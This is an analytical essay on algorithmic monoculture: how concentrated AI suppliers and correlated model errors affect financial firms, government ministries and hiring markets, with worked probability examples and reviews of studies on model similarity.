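Suppliers can also change a system after a firm has bought it. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group of practitioners that the Bank and the FCA convene, discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice. Its members saw these dependencies as a possible source of correlated risk. If a hundred lenders use one model, a single update could change how all of them assess the same borrower in the same week, without any of them deciding to change. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs that such risks were likely to increase and rejected their charge that the Bank had chosen to "wait and see".

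Most of this AI still does not make decisions. About 31% of the reported deployments are in operations and IT. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Most of these agents recommended actions for a person to decide on, and only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten firms used agents, or planned to use them, to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

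Those answers describe formal authority, not real authority. An employee who approves 200 recommendations a day and rejects one may be deferring to the system, or may have checked them all and found one error. Knowing what share of recommendations people overrule, and why, would help to distinguish the two cases.

Financial regulators seem to use much less AI than the firms they supervise. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a survey of 130 regulators, 48% of which were still exploring the technology. For now, a shared model is more likely to affect the banks than the officials who check them. That gap could be useful, because a regulator that later bought the same model as the banks would lose some of its independence from them.

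### What market shares imply

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates that three companies hold 88% of the enterprise market for language models. The estimate is widely quoted, but Menlo has invested in Anthropic, one of the three, and so has an interest in the ranking. The figure is best treated as a rough guide to the market.

Even taken at face value, 88% does not mean that 88% of firms share one analysis. A simple calculation shows the difference. If supplier 1 has a share s₁ of the market, supplier 2 a share s₂, and so on, the probability that two purchases picked at random went to the same supplier is

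s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure concentration. Suppose the three leaders divide their 88% equally, with about 29% each. Their part of the sum is then 3 × 0.293², or about 0.26, so roughly one pair of purchases in four would involve the same leading supplier. If one company had 60% and the others 14% each, the figure would rise to 0.40. The three largest suppliers in the Bank's survey have 54% between them, and an equal split there gives only about 0.10. (Smaller suppliers add a little in each case.)

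The total share of the top three suppliers is a poor measure of monoculture, because the division among them matters as much. The calculation treats each purchase as independent, but inside a ministry that gives everyone the same assistant, the probability that two people share a supplier is 1, whatever the national market looks like. It also counts two suppliers as two viewpoints, which would be wrong if their models described the world in much the same way.

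### What the records leave out

Public records of AI cover some uses much better than others. The UK government requires central bodies to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions such as national security. This rule clearly covers a system that helps decide a person's visa application, but it might not cover a tool that summarises flood evidence for a minister, even though the summary could affect thousands of households. Departments sometimes publish more than the rule requires, so the records also include useful entries for general assistants such as Redbox.

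AI use in defence is harder to observe. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which draws on a freedom of information request. If one model had introduced the same mistake into 20 papers, the ministry would have no central list of the papers to recheck.

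In the Guardian report *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, archived by News Sniffer, one critic wanted the government to log the mistakes made by Humphrey, the set of tools that includes Consult and Redbox. Whitehall sources replied that the government continually publishes evaluations. Both the log and the evaluations would help people judge accuracy, but a log of mistakes would not cover what an accurate summary had left out.

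Few public bodies record how an AI summary changed a decision, and usage figures don't measure this. A tool that a department runs once, on the responses to one consultation, could have more effect on the law than an assistant that thousands of officials use every day to correct their grammar. To measure the effect of AI summaries, a department could have officials summarise some of the same evidence without AI, show the two versions to different senior colleagues, and compare which options they choose.

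## Whether different AI models see the world alike

Each supplier was counted as a separate viewpoint in the calculation of market shares, which may overstate how many viewpoints there are. Suppose the flood minister distrusts the AI summary and asks an official to run the same evidence through another company's model, and both summaries put the wall first. She would probably take this as confirmation, but how strongly it supports the wall depends on why the models agree.

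Two models can resemble each other in four ways. They can give the same answers, as here. They can make the same mistakes, for example if both misread the map of the Terraces. They can raise the same topics, for example if both discuss walls and drains but neither mentions moving people out of the worst streets. And they can apply the same values, for example if both put avoided damage ahead of the number of homes protected. Each can occur without the others, so measuring one gives only indirect evidence of the rest.

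### The same mistakes

Agreement alone is poor evidence of a shared fault, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers can correct for this by looking only at the questions both models got wrong and checking how often their answers match.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Across 71 models, the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most questions have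 nine wrong options. Across 349 models there, the average pair matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

On Helm, coming from the same company made two models only about two percentage points more likely to make the same mistake. Accuracy mattered more. The researchers estimated that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. A ministry that buys the two best models on the market will get fewer mistakes overall, but when both models are wrong, they are more likely to agree, which makes the mistake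 harder to notice.

Some of this similarity may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option could mislead people too, and the measure does not distinguish a near miss from an absurd answer. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake.

In the researchers' other test, which was closer to office work, twenty models scored how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these scores with their own ratings. The differences between the models' scores and the human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65 between models (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). This probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unusual human rating would shift the differences for every model in the same direction.

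### The same answers

Many questions that officials ask have no single right answer, so researchers can't set correct answers aside when comparing models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests resembling real users' queries, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using software that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Identical texts score 1. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

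In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that any two answers to the same question will share a subject and usually a length and tone, which would raise these scores above the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated questions receive. They compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar models in the original study. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but that figure came from comparing answers by the same model, so it is weaker evidence about different suppliers.

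Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, the share was 90.2%. The critics therefore accept that the answers are concentrated, but they dispute the original description of two main clusters, rivers and weavers. They also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

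People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The critics tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but abandoned the sample because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

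Similar wording can also hide different reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026, as AI assistants spread quickly. The programs became more alike in their literal text. For example, more of them used 42 as the starting value for random numbers. But Burtch found no evidence that the programmers' approaches had become more alike. Two reports in the flood ministry could likewise share half their phrases and still rest on different models of the river.

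### The same topics

What a model leaves out may matter more to an informational viewpoint than how it words the rest. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tested this with climate policy. They put 64 versions of one request to 29 models, 50 times each. A typical version asked for a one-sentence answer giving the best concrete approach to the climate crisis. They then sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

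Eight families of models allowed a comparison between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and versions that had also gone through post-training. In this later stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Post-training moved the families in a common direction. Renewable energy became much more prominent in their answers, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became less so. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the largest models than for small base models. If 10% of the small base models' answers had mentioned it, for example, about 83% of the largest models' answers would have.

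The pattern also appeared in answers about poverty and homelessness. Post-training made universal basic income and retraining more prominent, and cut the odds that a model mentioned landlord reform by a factor of about 22.

Cheaper models from leading developers, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly followed the same pattern on climate, but they mentioned nuclear power far more often than the post-trained models in the eight families. This shows that a topic rarely mentioned by one generation of models can return in the next.

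The design probably exaggerates how much an official would miss, because a one-sentence answer leaves out nearly everything and a request for a page of options would bring in more. The researchers also gave the models no documents, whereas a ministry would usually supply its own. They did not measure which solutions work best, so some of the narrowing could be an improvement. But Peter and colleagues cite a separate study of 27 models, by Wright and others, which found that the models' answers contained a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. An official who replaced a search with a chatbot could therefore see less variety.

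### The same advice and values

Strategic advice involves both topics and values, because it requires choosing between aims. For the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven models to choose between two strategies in each of seven common business dilemmas. The models included Claude, Gemini, Grok, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Over 50 runs each, almost all the models favoured making a distinctive product over competing on cost, using AI to support workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term results. The models were divided only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

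The researchers treated an even split as neutral, but an even split would not necessarily be good advice, since long-term thinking may suit most firms. It would be a more serious fault if a model gave every firm the same advice when their circumstances called for different strategies. The evidence on this comes only from ChatGPT. In more than 15,000 trials, the researchers described organisations as different as a technology start-up and a traditional construction company. On average, this moved the share of favoured answers by only 11% from the baseline, sometimes up and sometimes down. The article doesn't specify which strategy each company should have chosen, so it is better evidence that the advice depended little on context than that it was wrong.

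Rewording the request hardly affected ChatGPT's preference for distinctive products or for supporting workers. Its answers to the other five dilemmas changed more, mostly because the researchers had reversed the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely. Two managers at the same firm could therefore get different advice because they typed the options in a different order, but that difference wouldn't give the firm a second viewpoint.

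The evidence on political values is less consistent. Peter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models mostly reflect the opinions of a small, privileged group, and that post-training strengthens the effect. But *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how favourably models treated politicians, countries and companies, and found weaker biases in models trained to follow instructions than in base models. Larger models had stronger biases. The language of the prompt affected the size of the biases more than their direction, so an official who repeated a question in French might get a milder answer with the same slant.

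None of these studies directly compares the politics of American and Chinese models. The high similarity between DeepSeek and GPT-4o came from general requests such as the one about phone cases. Two models could give similar answers to those requests and still give different answers about Taiwan, especially where governments regulate what models may say. It would be unsafe to assume either that models from different countries give similar answers to contested political questions or that their biases cancel out.

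### Why models converge

Some convergence is what anyone would want, because models that learn more facts should agree more often. The rest has several likely causes.

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the web. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that what a model writes depends on how often things appear in that text. Romasanta and colleagues explain their results the same way. Articles urging firms to find a "unique value proposition" far outnumber accounts of success through cheap supply chains, so models trained on this text recommend distinctiveness, even though Walmart succeeded with low prices.

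Experimental evidence for the effect of shared data comes from older and simpler systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often several systems all failed the same person, then divided this by how often it would happen by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, 1% will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 5%, the ratio is 5. Systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Systems built on a shared general-purpose model did not always have higher ratios, because the result depended on how developers had adapted the model. Two councils that build different applications on one model may therefore fail different people.

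Post-training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of a large set of answers. The reward models' scores tracked human ratings less closely when people rated several answers about equally. A reward model can therefore score one of several equally good answers above the rest, and training will then make that answer more common. This happens to each model separately, so models from different companies would converge only if their reward models gave high scores to similar answers. The common direction in the eight climate families suggests that they do, but does not prove it.

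Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) lists this among the causes of convergence, along with overlapping data and similar post-training. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers use similar designs and tune models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If several companies keep whatever changes raise the same scores, their models could grow more alike even if their training data didn't overlap.

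Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity they found remain unclear, partly because companies keep training details private.

### Where models differ

Models from different makers behave differently when a task requires them to trade one aim against another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play strategic games. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept cooperating even when told to act selfishly. GPT-4o's behaviour varied most with the language of the game, while Mistral Large behaved much the same in every language. These are older models, but the results show that similar training does not always produce similar behaviour. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also reports differences between models on questions where values conflict.

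Different methods can also lead to the same conclusion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out a research project from start to finish. According to its subtitle, they are "methodologically diverse" but "empirically consistent". This consistency is good if the data support only one conclusion, because agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method.

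Users can also get more varied answers from a single model. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers were much less similar by the researchers' measures. Among answers that contained an identifiable idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the new answers. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested ways of making models more inventive, reports a similar limit. Its prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models as a group still heavily favoured digital and technological solutions. An official who wants a non-technical option may have to notice that none was offered and ask for one.

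### Whether personalisation would divide people instead

AI systems increasingly adapt to each user, which may create the opposite risk to lock-in to one viewpoint. If an assistant learned what each official already believed and fitted its answers to that, a ministry's officials could end up with separate viewpoints and no common set of facts. Peter and colleagues mention this risk of echo chambers, but their experiment could not test it because it used no information about users.

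In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues tested whether personalised advice would keep a community's ideas varied. They simulated 100 researchers, each with 20 yes-or-no choices about methods and beliefs. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that helped one researcher could harm another. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, change one choice at random, or ask an AI system, which could revise four choices at once. The standard AI offered everyone part of a top performer's solution. The personalised AI tried every combination of the four choices and recommended the one that worked best with the researcher's other 16.

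In the version where researchers consulted the AI instead of exploring, the standard AI always produced the worst results. The personalised AI did best when researchers used it for a quarter of their exploring turns. When they used it for three-quarters, their community improved quickly, then stalled and ended up behind a community with no AI. By the later rounds the AI could offer little further improvement, but researchers who consulted it still gave up their turn to explore. Under heavy use, the community that did best was a mixed one, where half the researchers had the personalised AI and the other half explored for themselves. On harder problems, where each choice depended on ten others, heavy use of the personalised AI became an advantage.

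The simulated AI could measure exactly how good each option was, which no adviser to a flood ministry can do. All the researchers also shared one measure of success, so the simulation cannot represent people who become divided because they accept different facts. It is therefore evidence about variety among people with a common goal, and does not resolve the worry about fragmentation.

Both worries could come true at once. Romasanta and colleagues warn that advice can sound tailored to a firm while steering it towards the same few fashionable strategies. A personalised assistant might likewise tell one councillor that flood ponds save money and another that they help wildlife, and mention relocation to neither. The councillors would disagree about the reasons but choose from the same options.

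### How well the findings apply to current models

The most recent evidence concerns similarity in models' answers and topics. The climate study included models that were current in early 2026, and the critics of *Artificial Hivemind* found a strong concentration on one metaphor in newer models than the paper had tested. Models from different suppliers therefore tend to offer a similar range of ideas on open questions, though they are less alike than the early similarity scores implied. Models from three countries, including GPT-5, also showed the same strategic preferences, but the finding that these preferences persist in very different firms still depends on one model.

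Researchers have measured shared mistakes better than other similarities between models, but less recently. The newest models that Kim and colleagues name date from late 2024. The link they found between accuracy and matching mistakes suggests that later models still share mistakes. Confirming this would require harder questions, because recent models get so few of the old ones wrong.

The claim that models share values has the weakest support, because models behaved so differently in the strategic games. So the minister who buys a second model may well get a different judgement on a close trade-off between money and homes, but she has less reason to expect its output to include an option that the first model left out.

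## When one shared model makes decisions worse

A shared model can make every adviser more accurate and still make their collective advice worse. Suppose a minister asks five advisers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a flood wall will hold, and follows the majority. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

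10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

Now suppose all five advisers adopt one model that is right 80% of the time. Each adviser's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but they always agree, so the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 80%.

If only one or two advisers adopted the model, the group would gain, provided the model's mistakes were independent of the other advisers' mistakes.

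| Advisers using the model | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 86.3% |
| Two | 84.7% |
| Three or more | 80.0% |

Once three of the five advisers use the model, they outvote the other two, whose knowledge no longer affects the result. Yet each adviser who switches to the model becomes more accurate, so none of them has an obvious reason not to switch.

The Condorcet jury theorem describes the benefit of independent advisers. If the members of a group each have the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time with 11 advisers and about 98% with 25. Adding advisers lowers the majority's accuracy when each is right less than half the time. With five advisers who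 are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Real advisers are rarely independent. Suppose the original five have read the same briefing, and in a fraction c of cases they all share one judgement, which is right 70% of the time. Their majority's accuracy is then

0.7c + 0.837(1 − c) = 0.837 − 0.137c

This falls below the shared model's 80% once c passes about 27%. For five officials with the same training and documents, c could easily be higher than that, and the minister would then do better with the model.

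### Two firms and one shared ranking

In that example the minister combines the five answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers can suffer a similar loss when each decides alone. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and the order in which they hire is random. Each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Its own staff can make the list, or it can use a vendor's, which is more accurate but identical for every customer.

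In a simplified case, two firms hire from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. She ranks first on a private list 60% of the time and on the vendor's list 80% of the time. When she isn't first on a list, she is too far down for either firm to reach. Each firm's chance of hiring her is as follows.

| | Other firm uses private list | Other firm uses shared list |
|---|---|---|
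| **Firm uses private list** | 42% | 36% |
| **Firm uses shared list** | 56% | 40% |

A firm has a better chance of hiring the candidate with the shared list, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it, and each ends up with a 40% chance, when each would have had 42% if both had used private lists. The chance is lower because a second firm with the same list repeats the first firm's mistake, while one with its own list may still find a candidate the first firm missed.

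Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of private accuracy, some more accurate shared ranking has this effect if two conditions hold. First, a firm hiring second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Second, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the runner-up on the same list. They illustrate the second condition with a committee that needs to hire two people. After hiring its first choice, the committee could hire its runner-up or meet again the next day to rank everyone afresh, and it should meet again if the condition holds.

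This loss occurs without any shock, unlike the failure of a single crop, but only over a limited range of accuracy. In the simplified case, if the shared list found the outstanding candidate less than 75% of the time, one firm would prefer to keep its private list. Above 84%, both firms would be better off sharing.

### Many firms and the shape of the errors

The benefit of separate judgements can be much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value that all firms care about, but firms see only an estimate of it with random error. Under monoculture the firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture each firm uses its own algorithm or judgement to make a separate one. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. An applicant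 under polyculture therefore gets a job if her highest estimate clears the cutoff.

If very large errors are rare enough, polyculture comes to select almost only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, however inaccurate each firm is. Suppose each firm's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +10 points. With 100 firms, an applicant's highest estimate will almost always be between nine and ten points above her true value. An applicant who is two points better than another will therefore nearly always have the higher top estimate, even though any single firm could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

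The result reverses when errors are "long-tailed", meaning that huge errors are more common. Peng and Garg (2024) showed in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that an applicant's highest estimate then mostly reflects the largest error in her favour. As the number of firms grows, everyone's chance of a job becomes the same, whatever their ability. For some kinds of error between these extremes, adding firms makes little difference.

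The distribution of errors therefore matters as much as their average size. An AI system that is usually close but occasionally invents a figure could have long-tailed errors. If several such systems scored a set of options, choosing the option with the single highest score would be a bad method. Using each option's mean or median score would give one extreme error less influence.

Monoculture also benefits applicants in Peng and Garg's model. Under monoculture, everyone who is hired gets a job at their favourite firm, because an applicant whom one firm rates highly receives offers from all of them. Polyculture favours people who can send many applications, because each one is another chance of a high rating.

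### Whether a shared model excludes more people

Raghavan has since come to defend monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it is less harmful than its critics suppose. They begin with outcome homogenisation, in which a person gets the same result from every decision-maker. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio for shared failures measures this. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors fear that a shared hiring algorithm would shut some people out of work altogether.

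Hedden and Raghavan reply that the algorithm does not set the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Rejection by one firm also does not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next. A shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, and it could leave out better candidates, but it does not increase the number of people left out.

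Monoculture might still be more likely than polyculture to exclude a whole social group. One algorithm could easily be biased against the group, whereas 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share the bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that polyculture can exclude people in other ways. A candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second will be left jobless if each algorithm ranks a different person first. They conclude that the risk to groups depends on the available algorithms' biases. If every algorithm ranked one group or another last, monoculture would be certain to exclude a whole group, but if none did, only polyculture could exclude one.

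The argument about numbers holds for jobs, college places and, roughly, loans. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it fails where one decision does not use up an opportunity, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Many public services are like this. Suppose a disabled person can ask three organisations for help, each of which helps everyone it judges eligible but wrongly refuses one eligible person in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one eligible person in 1,000, but if they share a model, all three will refuse one in ten.

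Buying three models would not necessarily solve the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether several accurate models trained on one data set can avoid failing the same person. It considers a small group of qualified people who may be missing from the data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and then every model trained on it may reject them. A sample of 5,000 cuts that chance to under 1%. The paper also shows that repeating the training on the same data can help when mistakes come from random choices during training.

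### How independent the alternatives are

Both hiring models assume that separate evaluators make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan consider this implausible for people as well as algorithms. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. Comparing one shared algorithm with many humans who are assumed to be independent therefore makes the humans look better than they are.

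AI models from different companies also share mistakes, so a ministry that consulted five of them would not get five independent opinions, though it could still benefit. Five independent models that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 94% of the time. If they shared one judgement in half of all cases, the figure would fall to 87%, still above the 80% for one model alone. In this example, correlation reduces the benefit of using several equally good models, but removes it completely only if they always agree. The single model does better when the alternatives are also less accurate, as the five advisers were.

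The independence of a set of models is hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how often independent models ought to agree. Many models fail on hard questions, so researchers who treat every question as equally difficult can mistake difficulty for a shared fault. With only a few models, they can wrongly attribute all of the correlation to difficulty. The majority of models is wrong equally often whether the cause is difficulty or a shared fault, but the remedy differs, because changing supplier is unlikely to help with a hard question.

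### Whether firms would choose better for themselves

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage. If a shared algorithm overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by seeking new information and hiring them. They rely on *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026). (Jon Kleinberg wrote the two-firm paper with Raghavan.) Robert Kleinberg and his coauthors model any number of firms using any mixture of shared and private sources of advice. They prove that in equilibrium, when no firm could do better by changing its source alone, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve.

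The proof looks at the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement, and asks what happens to them in an equilibrium. There are two possibilities:

- Firms that choose earlier have already hired candidates worth at least half of the best total. The equilibrium is then worth at least half as well.
- Candidates worth more than half of the total are still available to the firms that would have hired them. Each of those firms could do at least as well, on average, by switching to the source it would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much between them.

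In the example of the outstanding candidate, the firms do best if one uses the shared list and the other a private one. Together they would then hire her 92% of the time, compared with 80% at the equilibrium, where both use the shared list, so the best total is only 1.15 times the equilibrium total. Hedden and Raghavan describe the possible loss as modest. Kleinberg and colleagues came close to a loss of half the value, which would not be modest for a flood budget, but they needed a contrived market to do so.

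The bound holds only if every source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Systematic bias breaks this condition. If the right order can be as little as half as likely as the wrong one, the best possible total can be up to five times the total at equilibrium. With no limit on bias, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A model whose viewpoint leaves something out may have this kind of bias. For example, a flood map that omits groundwater will always understate the danger to houses with wet cellars, and random error will not correct this.

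Firms in the model also choose their own sources and benefit when they choose well. Public bodies may have neither advantage. For example, a council may pay for its own flood study and still not get the funding.

### Combining many models into one

Hedden and Raghavan's strongest point is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single system that combines the outputs of several models. The five advisers' majority vote is a simple ensemble. If software collected their independent answers and gave each of them the majority answer, each adviser would be right 83.7% of the time instead of 70%, and the group would be as accurate as before.

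Hedden and Raghavan compared the alternatives in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all the firms used the same estimate of each candidate. In polyculture, each firm had its own. In the ensemble, every firm used the average of the polyculture firms' estimates. They ran one version in which firms took turns hiring one person each, and another in which all the firms hired ten people each at the same time.

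In every case, firms using the ensemble hired the best people on average over 1,000 runs. Polyculture was a close second, and the single model was last. Polyculture has as much information as the ensemble, but each firm uses only its own part. With 25 firms, the ensemble reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1 by averaging their estimates, and every firm gets the result.

The design favours arrangements with many estimates in two ways. First, it assumes independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. Second, the single model is no more accurate than each firm alone, although greater accuracy is the usual reason for adopting one. A sufficiently accurate single model could outperform polyculture, as it did in the two-firm case.

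They also doubt that large ensembles are practical. To combine the judgements of hiring managers across many firms, someone would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. One firm may know something from a personality test and another from social media, and a central designer may not think either worth collecting. Combining commercial AI models is much easier, because a ministry can send the same documents to several. But those models have more in common with each other than 25 managers who have each interviewed the candidate.

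### From hiring to policy

Hedden and Raghavan leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to later work, because those fields are structured differently from hiring. Government policy also differs from hiring. A candidate whom one firm overlooks can apply to another, so the labour market combines separate judgements without anyone organising it, but a flood scheme that a ministry overlooks may have no other funder. If a ministry wants the benefit of several analyses, it has to commission them and give each a way to affect the decision.

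Firms that share a ranking of job applicants also have to make some different choices, because they can't all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that competition would push drug companies with a shared model towards different compounds, since only one company can patent each. Councils have no such reason to differ, because a hundred of them can all build the same kind of pond.

The bigger difficulty is that the models all assume a correct ranking exists. The jury theorem can apply to whether a wall will hold, because that question has a right answer. But the choice between building the wall and protecting the Terraces depends partly on whether money or households should count for more. If five advisers disagree about that, averaging their scores produces a compromise between their aims rather than cancelling out random errors around a true value. Whoever sets the weights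 in an ensemble decides how much each aim counts, although the output may look like a more precise measurement.

Peng and Garg assume that all firms want the same qualities, but even they expect monoculture to do worse where firms want different ones, because a common score would give less weight to an applicant's particular strengths. The same would apply to councils with different needs.

Shared analysis may also change how people present their cases. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the worry that applicants could learn to raise their score on one algorithm without becoming better candidates. Councils could also learn which phrases raise a funding bid's score with an AI system. Under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, an applicant can still tailor an application to one firm's algorithm. An ensemble that averages several scores reduces how much an applicant gains by doing this.

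### When everyone is wrong at once

Some policy decisions are separate, with no vote or market to combine them. Suppose 100 councils each decide whether to strengthen a flood defence. If their own judgements are wrong 30% of the time and a shared model is wrong 20% of the time, using the model cuts the average number of mistakes from 30 to 20. On that measure, all the councils should adopt it, however correlated their mistakes become.

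But the risk of many councils being wrong at once differs greatly between the two arrangements, which the averages don't show. In the extreme case where the shared model is either right for every council or wrong for every council, there is a 20% chance that all 100 make the mistake. With independent judgements, the chance of more than 40 mistakes is about 1%. If emergency services can cope with 40 flooded towns but not 100, independent judgements could be safer, even though they are less accurate on average.

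*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) calculates when this is worth a loss of accuracy. Let r₁ be the expected error of the best model and r₂ that of a slightly worse one, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of farms that use the same model. The weight w measures how much the farms' combined error matters in addition to each farm's own. For a large number of farms that all use the best model, moving some of them to the worse one reduces the total loss if

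w > (r₂ − r₁) ÷ (2ρr₁)

If the second model's expected error is 10% higher and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is only 0.1. With w equal to 1, about 43% of farms should use the less accurate model. This assumes the two models' errors are unrelated. If the models tend to be wrong together, the benefit of diversifying shrinks and can disappear.

In financial markets, simultaneous decisions can cause harm even when each is sensible. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each fund's sale lowers the bond's price by half a percent. One mistaken sale does little damage, but if all ten funds sell on the same signal, the price falls by 5%. Investors who borrowed to buy the bond may then have to sell too, which lowers the price further.

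In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England said it expected AI to improve firms' decisions. But its Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of a few models or data sets could lead firms to take correlated positions, which are investments that tend to gain or lose value together, according to Finextra. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the committee examined what could happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

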